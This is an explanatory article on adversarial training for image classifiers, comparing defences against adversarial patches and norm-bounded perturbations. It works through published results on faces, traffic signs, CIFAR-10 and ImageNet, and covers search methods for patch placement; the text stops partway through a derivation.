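# Adversarial training against adversarial patches and norm-bounded perturbations

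## Patches, norm-bounded perturbations and adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, an attack searches for inputs that the current model gets wrong, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to correct those errors. Attacks on image models fall into two main families. A norm-bounded perturbation changes the whole image by a small amount, usually too small for a person to notice. An adversarial patch replaces one small connected region of the image with almost anything the attacker chooses. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists adversarial training among three classes of defence that have proved resilient, though it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images and takes a good deal of computing time.

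### What the attacker computes

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image, represented as an array of numbers, and outputs a probability for each class. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. Training uses images with known labels to set the function's many adjustable parameters, the weights θ. A loss L measures how wrong each output is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the true class. A probability of 0.9 on the true class gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

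Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The same backward pass can also compute the gradient with respect to the input, which measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses this gradient to change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

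Very small changes to pixel values can add up to a large rise in the loss because an image has so many pixels. Close to the original image, a change δ raises the loss by roughly the sum of gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to pixel value i. If no value may move by more than ε, that sum is largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient's sign, and it then equals ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed this single step in 2014 as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). For example, an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, holds 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. If the |gᵢ| average 0.0002 (an invented figure) and ε is 8, the linear estimate of the rise is 4.9, which would take the probability of the true class from 0.9 to below 0.01.

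### The norm-bounded attack

In general form, as Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, write it, the attacker solves

maximise L(f(x + δ; θ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

where x is the image, y its true label and ‖δ‖ₚ a norm, meaning a measure of the size of the change. Four measures come up in this literature. ℓ0 counts the pixels that change (strictly it is not a norm, since doubling a change leaves the count where it was). ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes, ℓ2 is the square root of the sum of their squares, and ℓ∞ is the largest single change. On a grey image of four pixels with values (100, 200, 250, 40) they come out like this:

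| Change δ | New image | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −4, 0, 0) | (103, 196, 250, 40) | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| (8, −8, −8, 8) | (108, 192, 242, 48) | 4 | 32 | 16 | 8 |
| (0, 0, 0, 200) | (100, 200, 250, 240) | 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

An ℓ∞ limit of 8 allows the faint changes in the top two rows but not the repainted pixel in the bottom row, while an ℓ0 limit of 1 allows only the repainted pixel. Most work on CIFAR-10 uses the ℓ∞ limit of 8, or 8/255 when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

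FGSM assumes that the loss keeps rising in a straight line all the way to the limit, which it often doesn't. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each. (The name comes from minimising the negative of the loss; the attack climbs.) For an ℓ∞ limit it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random δ with every entry between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
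3. Add α times the sign of the gradient to δ, where α is the step size.
4. Clip every entry of δ back to the range from −ε to ε. This is the projection.
5. Clip x + δ to the range of valid pixel values, and go back to step 2 until the steps run out.

Suppose that on the four-pixel image the attack has reached δ = (7, −3, 4, −7), with ε = 8 and α = 2, and that the gradient there is (0.9, −0.2, 0.5, −1.4). The step uses only the gradient's signs, (+, −, +, −), not its size, and gives (9, −5, 6, −9). Clipping to ±8 gives (8, −5, 6, −8). Adding this to the image gives (108, 195, 256, 32), but no pixel can exceed 255, so the third one drops to 255 and its δ to 5. For an ℓ2 limit, the attack instead shrinks the whole vector to length ε if it is longer than that.

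In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained on CIFAR-10 with 7 steps of size 2 and ε = 8. The steps can move a pixel 14 units in total, which is enough to reach either edge of the allowed range from its original value and still have steps left to turn back.

### Filling a patch with the same method

A patch attack needs a mask m, an array of the same shape as the image with ones where the patch goes and zeros elsewhere. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, write the attacked image as

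x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Note that δ has changed its meaning. In the norm-bounded attack it is an amount to add to the image, and here it holds the new pixel values themselves. With m = (0, 0, 1, 1) and δ = (0, 0, 10, 240), the four-pixel image becomes (100, 200, 10, 240).

PGD works for patches with almost no changes. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to δ is the gradient with respect to x′ multiplied by m, so it is zero outside the patch and the update doesn't change those pixels. If the gradient at x′ is (0.9, −0.2, −0.5, 1.4), masking leaves (0, 0, −0.5, 1.4). A step of 20 takes the patch values from (10, 240) to (−10, 260), and clipping to valid pixel values gives (0, 255). There is no clip to ±ε, so the range of valid pixel values is the only limit on the patch's content.

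Wu and colleagues describe a rectangle containing ℓ∞ noise with a limit that can be as high as 255, which is no limit in practice. They note that this resembles an ℓ0 attack, with the added condition that the changed pixels must be adjacent.

A small patch and a norm-bounded perturbation can change an image by similar total amounts. An 8×8 patch on a CIFAR-10 image covers 192 of the 3,072 values. Each can move by at least 127.5, because one end of the 0–255 range is always at least that far away, so the patch can make changes with an ℓ1 total of at least 24,480. An ℓ∞ perturbation with ε = 8 over the whole image can total 24,576. The patch concentrates the change in a small area while the perturbation spreads it across the image, and there is no obvious reason why training against one should prepare a model for the other.

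A patch or norm-bounded perturbation has little value as an attack if it changes what the image shows. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) includes this condition in its definition of an adversarial example, which requires that the model's label changes, a human annotator's label does not, and the altered image stays close to the original in the features the annotator uses. A small enough ε meets this condition for norm-bounded perturbations. A patch could hide the object, so Rao and colleagues keep theirs off the central 10×10 pixels. The attacker still has to search separately for a position in the remaining area, since the pixel gradient does not determine it.

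### Kinds of patch and kinds of access

Rao and colleagues compute image-specific patches, a fresh one for every picture. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, looked for a universal patch p that works on pictures the attacker has never seen. They maximised the average of

log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))

over many images x, locations l and transformations t. Here A rotates and scales the patch and pastes it into the image, and ŷ is the class that the attacker wants the model to output. Because the patch has to do well on average over all of these, it doesn't depend on any particular background. The price is size. Brown and colleagues note that a patch like this must be much larger than the change that fools a known model on one known image.

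Their attack is also targeted, meaning that it tries to make the model predict a chosen class ŷ, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. The targeted attacker lowers the loss on ŷ instead of raising the loss on the true label y, as an untargeted attacker would.

In training, an image-specific untargeted patch is a stronger attack than a universal patch. For any image and fixed mask, the highest loss a patch can cause is at least as high as the loss from a universal patch in the same place. A model that withstood the true maximum on every image would therefore also withstand universal patches of that shape. Real attackers can seldom use an image-specific patch, because they would need to know in advance exactly what the camera will record.

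NIST classifies attackers by their knowledge of the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge, including the architecture and training data, and can compute the gradients above directly. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge and may only be able to submit images and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker is somewhere in between and might, for example, know the architecture but not the weights. Without the weights, an attacker can estimate gradients from many queries, or build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target. Brown and colleagues tested transfer by optimising a patch on four classifiers and trying it on a fifth. Anyone who trains a model has its weights, so the attacks used in adversarial training are normally white-box.

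### The early physical attacks

Interest in patches grew out of three demonstrations with printed objects. For *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames that cost about $0.22 a pair and covered about 6.5% of the pixels in a face image. Three of the researchers wore such frames and escaped recognition in at least 80% of attempts, although one needed a larger pair against one of the two face-recognition networks tested.

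Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory image and, after they cropped each frame to the sign, in 84.8% of the video frames they sampled from a moving car. Brown and colleagues printed their universal patch and laid it on a table beside a banana, which changed the classifier's output from "banana" at 97% confidence to "toaster" at 99%.

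*Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) uses one or two plain black or white stickers instead of a separate design for each sign. However, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models and found that 28 of 30 test combinations had no effect, though some functions failed every time. One likely reason is that once these cars detect a sign, they keep it in memory until they have driven past. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, while an attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once. A car may thus resist a hiding patch even if its classifier is vulnerable.

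### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues state the goal of adversarial training in one line:

minimise over θ the average, over the training data, of [ maximum over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

S is the set of allowed changes, such as all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8. The inner maximization computes the attack, and the outer minimization trains the model against it. For patches, Rao and colleagues replace x + δ with the masked image and maximize over both m and δ. They also include the ordinary loss on unattacked images by leaving half of each batch clean.

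In practice the two parts alternate. For each batch of images, the training procedure runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights on the attacked images with their true labels. The attack has to run again each time because an image that fooled earlier weights may not fool the current ones. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times per batch, because each image gets a new random start the next time it is used.

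The formula is appealing because a small enough inner maximum on an image guarantees that no change in S can fool the model there. But nobody computes that maximum. The loss of a deep network has many peaks as a function of the pixels, and PGD climbs whichever one is nearby. The loss it reaches is a lower bound on the true maximum, so a failed attack doesn't prove that the model is safe on that image.

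Mądry and colleagues offer good evidence that PGD does well at finding high-loss perturbations within an ℓ∞ bound. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. It reached many local maxima that were far apart but had similar losses, with no outliers. They concede that a rare, much higher maximum could still exist, but argue that methods using only gradients would struggle to find it.

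The theoretical justification for training is also incomplete. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the inner maximum is a valid direction for improving the weights if the function is smooth. Common networks are not smooth in the required sense, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training. The network also has to be large enough. Small networks that they trained against PGD ended up predicting the same class for every image.

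A weak inner attack can seriously undermine adversarial training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with several inner attacks, all with ε = 8/255, and tested the classifiers against a much stronger PGD attack with 50 steps and 10 restarts. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under the attack.

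| Attack during training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from zero | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the two complete failures, and using a single step can't fully explain them, since two of the one-step models are fairly robust. Both failed models trained on examples in which practically every pixel value had moved by exactly ε up or down. A step of ε from zero does this, and so does a step of 2ε from a random start after clipping. The model then sees only the corners of the allowed set and can learn to handle those while remaining vulnerable everywhere else. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. When they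 stopped the zero-start training early, the model kept 38.86% robust accuracy, with a clean accuracy of only 71.14%, so it had some robustness before the collapse.

The network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD remained partly accurate under attack, but its accuracy depended on the attack method. It classified 56.1% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

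## Choosing the attack to train against

FGSM and PGD both search for changes inside the ℓ∞ limit. Patches lie mostly outside it, so accuracy under PGD is a poor guide to accuracy under a patch. ℓ∞ training and patch training also cannot replace each other. In published tests, ℓ∞ training had very uneven effects on patch attacks, from a useful gain on road signs to a large loss on faces. Patch training gave partial protection against ℓ∞ perturbations on signs and none on faces.

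### How far the two sets overlap

With pixel values from 0 to 1, the two attackers can change a 32×32 colour image as follows:

| | 8×8 patch | ℓ∞ perturbation, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Values it can change | 192 | 3,072 |
| Largest change to one value | 1 | 0.031 |
| Largest ℓ2 size | √192 ≈ 13.9 | √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74 |

The sets of 8×8 patches and ℓ∞ perturbations overlap only in faint changes confined to one square, whose ℓ2 size is at most 0.43. A patch that turns one black pixel white breaks the ℓ∞ limit, and a perturbation that shifts every pixel doesn't fit inside any 8×8 square. ℓ∞ training rarely produces changes in the overlap, because PGD moves nearly every pixel.

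Raising ε until the ℓ∞ set covers every patch doesn't work either. A patch can move any pixel value by at least half the range, so ε would have to be at least 0.5. But with ε = 0.5 the attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can do better than guessing on that image.

A rough calculation suggests that protection might still carry over if the loss gradient is spread evenly over the image. Let G be the sum of |gᵢ|, the sizes of the loss gradient, over all pixel values. By the linear estimate, the ℓ∞ attack raises the loss by εG, or 0.031G. A patch raises it by the part of G under the patch times the distance each value can move in the harmful direction, which is perhaps 0.5 on average. An 8×8 patch covers a sixteenth of the image, so with an evenly spread gradient it also raises the loss by 0.031G. Training that makes G smaller should then help against both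 attacks.

However, the patch attacker chooses the position. If half of G comes from one 8×8 square, a patch there raises the loss by 0.25G, eight times as much as the ℓ∞ attack. This estimate is crude because a linear approximation is unreliable for pixel changes as large as those a patch makes. Still, it gives a reason to expect the protection to vary across datasets and models.

### ℓ∞ training and smoothing against physical attacks

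Wu and colleagues tested three existing defences against simulated versions of the eyeglass-frame and stop-sign attacks. One was ordinary adversarial training with PGD, at ε = 4 and ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. Training at ε = 16 made no progress.

To reach larger limits, they used curriculum adversarial training, which raises the difficulty in stages. They trained a model at ε = 4, continued training it at ε = 8, and kept doubling ε up to 32.

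Their third defence, randomized smoothing, trains the classifier on images with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ instead of searching for attacks. At test time it classifies many noisy copies of the image (1,000 in these experiments) and outputs the most common answer. A small change to the image can shift the vote only slightly, which makes a certificate possible. If the winning class has probability p under the noise, no change with an ℓ2 size below σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 1 and p = 0.99, that radius is about 2.3. An 8×8 patch can have an ℓ2 size of 13.9, so the certificate doesn't cover it.

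The face data were 224×224-pixel photographs of ten people from the VGGFace collection, with 470 images for testing. The sign data came from LISA, a collection of US traffic signs, which Wu and colleagues cropped to 32×32 pixels. They pasted in the frames and stickers digitally, without printing or photographing them, and optimised their content with full access to each model.

None of the ℓ∞-trained face models withstood the eyeglass attack well once it ran for more than 20 iterations. Ordinary training at ε = 8 did best, but accuracy still fell below 40% under strong attacks and was below 70% on clean images. The curriculum models kept more clean accuracy but were far less robust. Smoothing did worst, with accuracy below 20% even under fairly weak attacks.

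The order was different on stop signs. Under the strongest attack, with 1,000 iterations, the undefended model classified 25% of the signs correctly, the best curriculum model 42.5% and the best smoothed model 62.5%. The test set held only 40 signs, so the curriculum model's advantage over no defence was seven signs. The results for both defences are also slightly optimistic because they are for the best variant of each. In the same test, a model trained on generated patches reached 90.5%.

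### Where ℓ∞ training makes patches more effective

Wu and colleagues also tried the kind of universal patch that Brown and colleagues introduced, at random positions and in several sizes. The accuracies below are percentages for the curriculum model with ε = 16 and for smoothing with σ = 0.5.

| Share of image covered | Faces: undefended | Faces: curriculum | Faces: smoothing | Signs: undefended | Signs: curriculum | Signs: smoothing |
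|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.30 | 94.15 | 97.66 | 98.38 | 96.77 | 95.39 |
| 5% | 80.69 | 48.26 | 81.05 | 75.87 | 86.93 | 83.28 |
| 10% | 41.21 | 34.38 | 58.83 | 58.62 | 70.21 | 68.17 |
| 15% | 19.41 | 28.85 | 33.92 | 40.68 | 66.11 | 53.86 |
| 20% | 9.76 | 23.54 | 26.55 | 33.10 | 51.13 | 48.79 |
| 25% | 5.75 | 19.02 | 14.74 | 22.47 | 40.77 | 33.10 |

When a patch covered 5% of a face, curriculum training lowered accuracy by 32 points, and the loss of clean accuracy accounts for only about 5 of those points. All eight face models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, with or without a curriculum, did worse than the undefended model at this patch size, with accuracies between 21.80% and 57.38%. Wu and colleagues don't explain the drop.

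The curriculum model does better at larger sizes but still isn't much use. Its 19.02% is poor, since guessing among ten people would be right about 10% of the time. The undefended model's 5.75% is worse than guessing, presumably because a targeted patch pulls its answers towards one chosen person. Part of the "gain" at 25% may therefore come from the model giving a different wrong answer instead of the chosen one.

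Smoothing looks better here than under the eyeglass attack, partly because of the choice of σ. The paper's summary comparison uses σ = 1 for faces, which gave 61.99% at the 5% patch size, but the σ = 0.5 model did better at every size up to 20%.

On signs, curriculum training at ε = 16 helped at every patch size, but the results depended heavily on ε. With a 10% patch, the curriculum model scored 57.32% at ε = 4, slightly below the undefended model. At ε = 32 it scored 51.57%, and its clean accuracy was only 63.78%. The face and sign experiments differ in image size, network and number of classes, so they don't show which of these determines whether ℓ∞ training helps or harms. Someone with a new dataset would therefore need to measure even the direction of the effect.

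### Patch-trained models under ℓ∞ attack

Wu and colleagues also ran the reverse test, attacking four patch-trained models for each dataset with 20 steps of ℓ∞ PGD. The table gives the range of accuracy, in percent, over these four models and, for comparison, the accuracy of the curriculum model with ε = 16.

| ℓ∞ limit | Faces: undefended | Faces: patch-trained | Faces: curriculum | Signs: undefended | Signs: patch-trained | Signs: curriculum |
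|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44.04 | 33.40–40.64 | 88.08 | 89.54 | 89.54–91.81 | 95.03 |
| 4 | 1.70 | 0.43–3.40 | 83.83 | 61.58 | 76.57–79.52 | 92.51 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 73.62 | 24.65 | 39.02–46.86 | 86.76 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 35.96 | 5.14 | 5.83–7.84 | 54.01 |

On faces, patch training did not help against this attack and was slightly harmful at ε = 2. Wu and colleagues conclude that it is largely unhelpful, which they see as natural because patch training assumes an attacker who changes about 5% of the scene, while an ℓ∞ attacker changes every pixel. Their conclusion understates the results on signs, where patch training added 14 to 22 points at ε = 8, although curriculum training added 62.

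Patch-trained models also did better than undefended ones against the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few scattered pixels. JSMA is not a strong attack, however, which weakens this evidence. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) compared a version of JSMA with their own random search on a standard classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When each attack could change 50 pixels, the JSMA version produced an error rate of 42.6% and the random search 98.2%.

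### Mismatched attacks or training that is too hard

Wu and colleagues consider two explanations for why ℓ∞ training does so badly against patches. Norm-bounded attacks might be so hard to defend against that the training never produces a robust model of any kind. Or the training might work against norm-bounded attacks but not against patches.

The results favour the mismatch as the explanation, because the same models do well against the attacks they were trained on. At ε = 8, the face model trained with a curriculum classified 73.62% of images correctly, while the undefended model got none right. Under ℓ2 changes of size 3, smoothing with σ = 1 kept accuracy on faces at 82.98%, compared with 3.19% without a defence. Testing with 20 PGD steps probably overstates robustness somewhat, but is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

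The mismatch between the training attack and patches explains why the models that Wu and colleagues managed to train don't resist patches. But they couldn't simply raise ε, because training became too difficult. Ordinary training stalled at ε = 16, and curriculum training at ε = 32 reduced clean accuracy on signs by a third.

A later experiment in *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) separates the two explanations better by comparing training on scattered pixels with training on patches. Both attackers can set the pixels they control to any value, so they differ mainly in how those pixels are arranged. Sparse-PGD stores the new pixel content in one array and a score for every pixel in another. Each step updates both arrays along the gradient, and only the highest-scoring pixels in the image change. For patches, the method scores patch positions instead of single pixels.

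Zhong and Liu tested the models with two versions of this attack and with the random search of Croce and colleagues, and counted an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every attack. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Accuracies are in percent.

| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: one 5×5 patch | ImageNet-100: clean | ImageNet-100: one 14×14 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
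| Undefended | 93.9 | 1.7 | 83.0 | 1.7 |
| Scattered pixels | 89.8 | 26.7 | 86.2 | 14.6 |
| Patches | 89.5 | 55.9 | 80.0 | 39.6 |

Scattered-pixel attacks were not too hard for the models to train against. The CIFAR-10 model kept 61.7% accuracy when the attacker could change any 20 pixels, and the ImageNet-100 model kept 61.2% when the attacker could change any 200. Against a patch of about the same area, both models' accuracy fell to less than half those levels. Training on patches instead roughly doubled accuracy against patches on CIFAR-10 and raised it even more on ImageNet-100.

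These results also show that training and test attacks can be mismatched even when the training attack is able to produce every test patch. During training, Zhong and Liu let the attack change about six times as many pixels as in the test, or 120 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 1,200 on ImageNet-100. A 5×5 patch has 25 pixels and a 14×14 patch has 196. The scattered-pixel attack could therefore have produced any of the test patches, but the models still handled them badly. This is probably because a 20-step attack that can choose any pixels almost never picks a solid block. Anyone who trains on a very general attack to cover patches should check that the attack actually generates them.

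### Stronger models and larger datasets

The face and sign datasets were small, and ℓ∞ training has improved since 2019, but it still doesn't give much robustness to large local changes. Zhong and Liu attacked four strong ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models that other groups had released. The models' accuracy fell from 84.6–92.4% on clean images to 5.3–6.7% when the attacker could change any 20 pixels. Models trained with an ℓ1 limit, which allows large changes to a few pixels, kept about 17% accuracy. Croce and colleagues found a similar ordering with 24 pixels, with 14.3% accuracy for an ℓ2-trained model and 19.0% for an ℓ1-trained one.

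An attack that can change pixels anywhere is a harsher test than a patch of the same area, because the attacker could still choose pixels that form a block. The results therefore don't directly measure accuracy against patches, but they show that a high rank among ℓ∞-trained models is no reason to expect robustness to large changes in a few pixels.

The evidence on patch attacks against full-size ImageNet classifiers comes from ready-made patches. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) optimised ten universal patches on three older networks and pasted them at random positions and angles into 5,000 images. Each patch measures 50×50 pixels, about 5% of the image. Three adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network, fell in accuracy from 62.5% to 49.5%, from 64.1% to 48.6% and from 53.5% to 38.5%. Three ordinary networks of other designs lost more, between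 20 and 28 points, but they started higher and ended at similar accuracy, between 41% and 54%.

The patches made the adversarially trained models output the attacker's chosen class on at most 0.5% of images, compared with 1.7% to 10.6% for the three ordinary networks. ℓ∞ or ℓ2 training may therefore help more against an attacker who needs one particular wrong answer than against one who will accept any error.

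Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, reused three of these patches and compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained by the fast one-step method of Wong, Rice and Kolter. They placed each patch over the part of the image that a separate network most confidently marked as an object. Among images that each model had classified correctly without a patch, the attack succeeded this often:

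| Patch and size | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plate, 50×50 | 46% | 39% |
| Electric guitar, 50×50 | 36% | 30% |
| Typewriter keyboard, 50×50 | 37% | 26% |
| Plate, 25×25 | 21% | 14% |
| Electric guitar, 25×25 | 22% | 12% |
| Typewriter keyboard, 25×25 | 20% | 12% |

Adversarial training lowered the attack's success rate in every row. But these rates exclude images that the model misclassifies without an attack, and adversarial training increases the number of those. Pintor and colleagues measured 53.5% clean accuracy for the model from Wong, Rice and Kolter. If the attack changes 39% of those correct answers, the model still classifies about 33% of all images correctly. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of roughly 76%, so after losing 46% of its correct answers it would still classify about 41% of all images correctly. A user who wants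 the fewest total errors under this attack would do better with the ordinary model.

Both ImageNet tests are also weak, as Pintor and colleagues acknowledge of theirs, because the patches were not made for the models being tested. Patches optimised against the model itself can be far more effective. Croce and colleagues ran the white-box patch attack of Rao, Stutz and Schiele on an ordinary ResNet, optimising a separate patch for each image. The attack succeeded 82.2% of the time with patches of only 20×20 pixels, less than a sixth of the area of a 50×50 patch. A white-box attack would very probably lower the accuracy of the adversarially trained models too, so the modest benefits in these tests are best read as an upper limit.

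Robustness is similarly narrow with other attacks. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) evaluated ImageNet defences on a set of attacks not used in their training, including four new ones, and found that the defences gave little robustness to them.

### Matching the training to the attacker

The defender should choose the training attack based on what the attacker can physically change. Someone who can only put a sticker on a sign, wear printed glasses or hold up a picture controls a limited area of the scene, but can put almost anything there. The defender should then train on patches, with a size based on the largest object that could plausibly go unnoticed. Such an attacker can't change every pixel by a chosen amount, so there is little reason to use ℓ∞ training as well. If the model already has ℓ∞ training for some other reason, the defender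 should test it against patches before use, since the face results show that this training can make a model less robust to them.

An attacker who can edit an image file, for instance before uploading it to an automatic filter, can use norm-bounded perturbations. Norm-bounded training suits this threat if a person also looks at the images and would reject one with a visible patch. If nobody looks at them, the attacker can paste in a patch just as easily, so the model needs training against both attacks.

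## Finding the patch's position: exhaustive, gradient-guided and local search

Adversarial training against patches requires an attack that chooses the patch's position as well as its pixels. PGD can optimize the pixels inside a given mask, but it can't move the mask. If the attack uses positions where a patch has little effect, the model trains on examples that are too easy, however well PGD optimizes the pixels.

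Kimhi and colleagues measured how much position matters by pasting ready-made patches onto ImageNet photographs at positions two pixels apart. Among images that an ordinary ResNet-50 had classified correctly, the 50×50 "Plate" patch caused an error at one or more positions on 84%, and at a single random position on 39%. These percentages probably come from a small part of the data, because the 110 million forward passes the paper reports (each is one run of the network on one image) would cover only about 1% of its combinations of image, patch and size. The gap is still large, and putting the patch over the object closes little of it. Large parts of an object were not especially vulnerable.

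### Why position and content are hard to optimise together

PGD can optimize a patch's pixel values because they can change by small amounts, which gives the loss a gradient with respect to them. It can't optimize the patch's position the same way, because the position is a pair of whole numbers. Moving the patch sideways by one pixel switches one column of mask entries from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the loss jumps to a new value instead of changing gradually.

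Comparing positions fairly also takes a lot of computation. A position's value to the attacker is the highest loss that any patch content can cause there. Content that works at one position may do little at another, because its effect depends on the surrounding pixels and on what the patch covers. Each candidate position therefore needs its own run of PGD.

Wu and colleagues rejected running PGD at every possible position as too slow. On their 224×224 face images, a 100×50 rectangle has 125 × 175 = 21,875 possible positions. Fifty PGD steps at each position, with a forward and a backward pass per step, take about 2.2 million passes for one image. On a 32×32 traffic sign, a 7×7 rectangle has 676 positions, and 30 steps at each take 40,560 passes.

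### Trying a grey rectangle at every grid position

Wu and colleagues' own attack, the rectangular occlusion attack (ROA), settles the position before it fills the rectangle. With exhaustive position search it runs as follows:

1. Put a plain grey rectangle, with every value at 127.5, at one position on a grid.
2. Run the classifier on the result and record the loss.
3. Do the same at every other grid position and keep the one with the highest loss.
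4. Fill the rectangle at that position by PGD.

The grid spacing, or stride, was 5 pixels for faces and 2 for signs. The top-left corner of a 100×50 rectangle can take 25 positions in one direction (0, 5, and so on up to 120) and 35 in the other (up to 170), so the search needs 25 × 35 = 875 forward passes. For the 7×7 rectangle, it needs 13 × 13 = 169. In the last step, PGD could change each value by up to 127.5, which covers the whole range from 0 to 255 when starting from grey.

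The grey rectangle stands in for the finished patch during the search, but the best position for the rectangle may not be the best for the patch. A grey rectangle works mainly by hiding what the classifier relies on. In Wu and colleagues' face examples, ROA covers the upper lip and the eyes, which also makes the person harder for a human to recognise. A finished patch can also add evidence for a wrong class, which may work better at a different position. For example, if grey raises the loss to 1.2 at position A and 0.9 at position B, but the losses after PGD are 2.0 and 4.6 (invented figures), the search chooses A and misses the higher loss at B. The search also undervalues any area that is already grey, such as a road surface, because a grey rectangle changes almost nothing there.

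One safeguard is to run PGD at the best three grey positions instead of only the best one. With 50 steps per filling, this adds 200 passes to the attack on a face, which is modest compared with the 875 the search has already used.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026) still used a grey probe in *InfraQR*, which attacks models that match infrared images with text descriptions. They allowed patches only along the image's edges. They tried a grey square at five positions on each edge (16 distinct positions rather than 20, because neighbouring edges share a corner), kept the position where it most weakened the match with the correct description, and then optimised the patch's content there. They chose the position first, rather than optimising it jointly with the content, partly so that they could compare several patch designs in the same place.

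An attack can also use plain grey rectangles alone. *PatchAttack* (2020) chose their positions and sizes by reinforcement learning, a method that learns by trial and reward.

### Shortlisting positions by gradient

Most of the 875 forward passes go to positions that turn out not to matter. ROA's gradient-guided position search tries to rule those out in advance:

1. Run one forward and one backward pass on the unpatched image to get the gradient g of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
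2. At each grid position, add up the squared gradients gᵢ² inside the rectangle.
3. Keep the C positions with the highest sums.
4. Try the grey rectangle at those C positions only, and keep the one with the highest loss.
5. Fill the rectangle there by PGD.

The second step still covers every grid position, but it only adds numbers and doesn't run the network. Wu and colleagues set C to 30 for faces and 10 for signs. The table lists the number of forward and backward passes for one image, with 50 PGD steps for a face and 30 for a sign.

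| | Face, 100×50 rectangle | Sign, 7×7 rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| Full PGD at every pixel position | 2,187,500 | 40,560 |
| Exhaustive search, position only | 875 | 169 |
| Exhaustive search, with filling | 975 | 229 |
| Gradient-guided search, position only | 32 | 12 |
| Gradient-guided search, with filling | 132 | 72 |

On faces, the shortlist cuts the computation for the position search by a factor of 27, but for the whole attack by only about 7, because filling the rectangle takes as much computation as before. On signs, it cuts the computation for the whole attack by a factor of about 3. The saving grows with image size and shrinks with the number of PGD steps. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the shortlist slightly reduced the trained face models' robustness to eyeglass frames.

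Many of the 30 shortlisted positions may be near-duplicates. Two 100×50 rectangles offset by 5 pixels horizontally or vertically share at least 90% of their area, so their sums are nearly equal. If one part of the face has strong gradients, a five-by-six block of neighbouring positions around it can fill the whole list. The grey trials then compare 30 nearly identical positions and miss any weak spot elsewhere. A simple remedy would be to drop any candidate that overlaps heavily with a higher-scoring one, as object detectors do with duplicate boxes.

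### What the gradient score measures

Let R be the set of pixel values under the rectangle and r their new content. By the linear estimate, covering them changes the loss by

ΔL ≈ Σ gᵢ(rᵢ − xᵢ), summed over i in R

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this sum is at most

√(Σ gᵢ²) × √(Σ (rᵢ − xᵢ)²)

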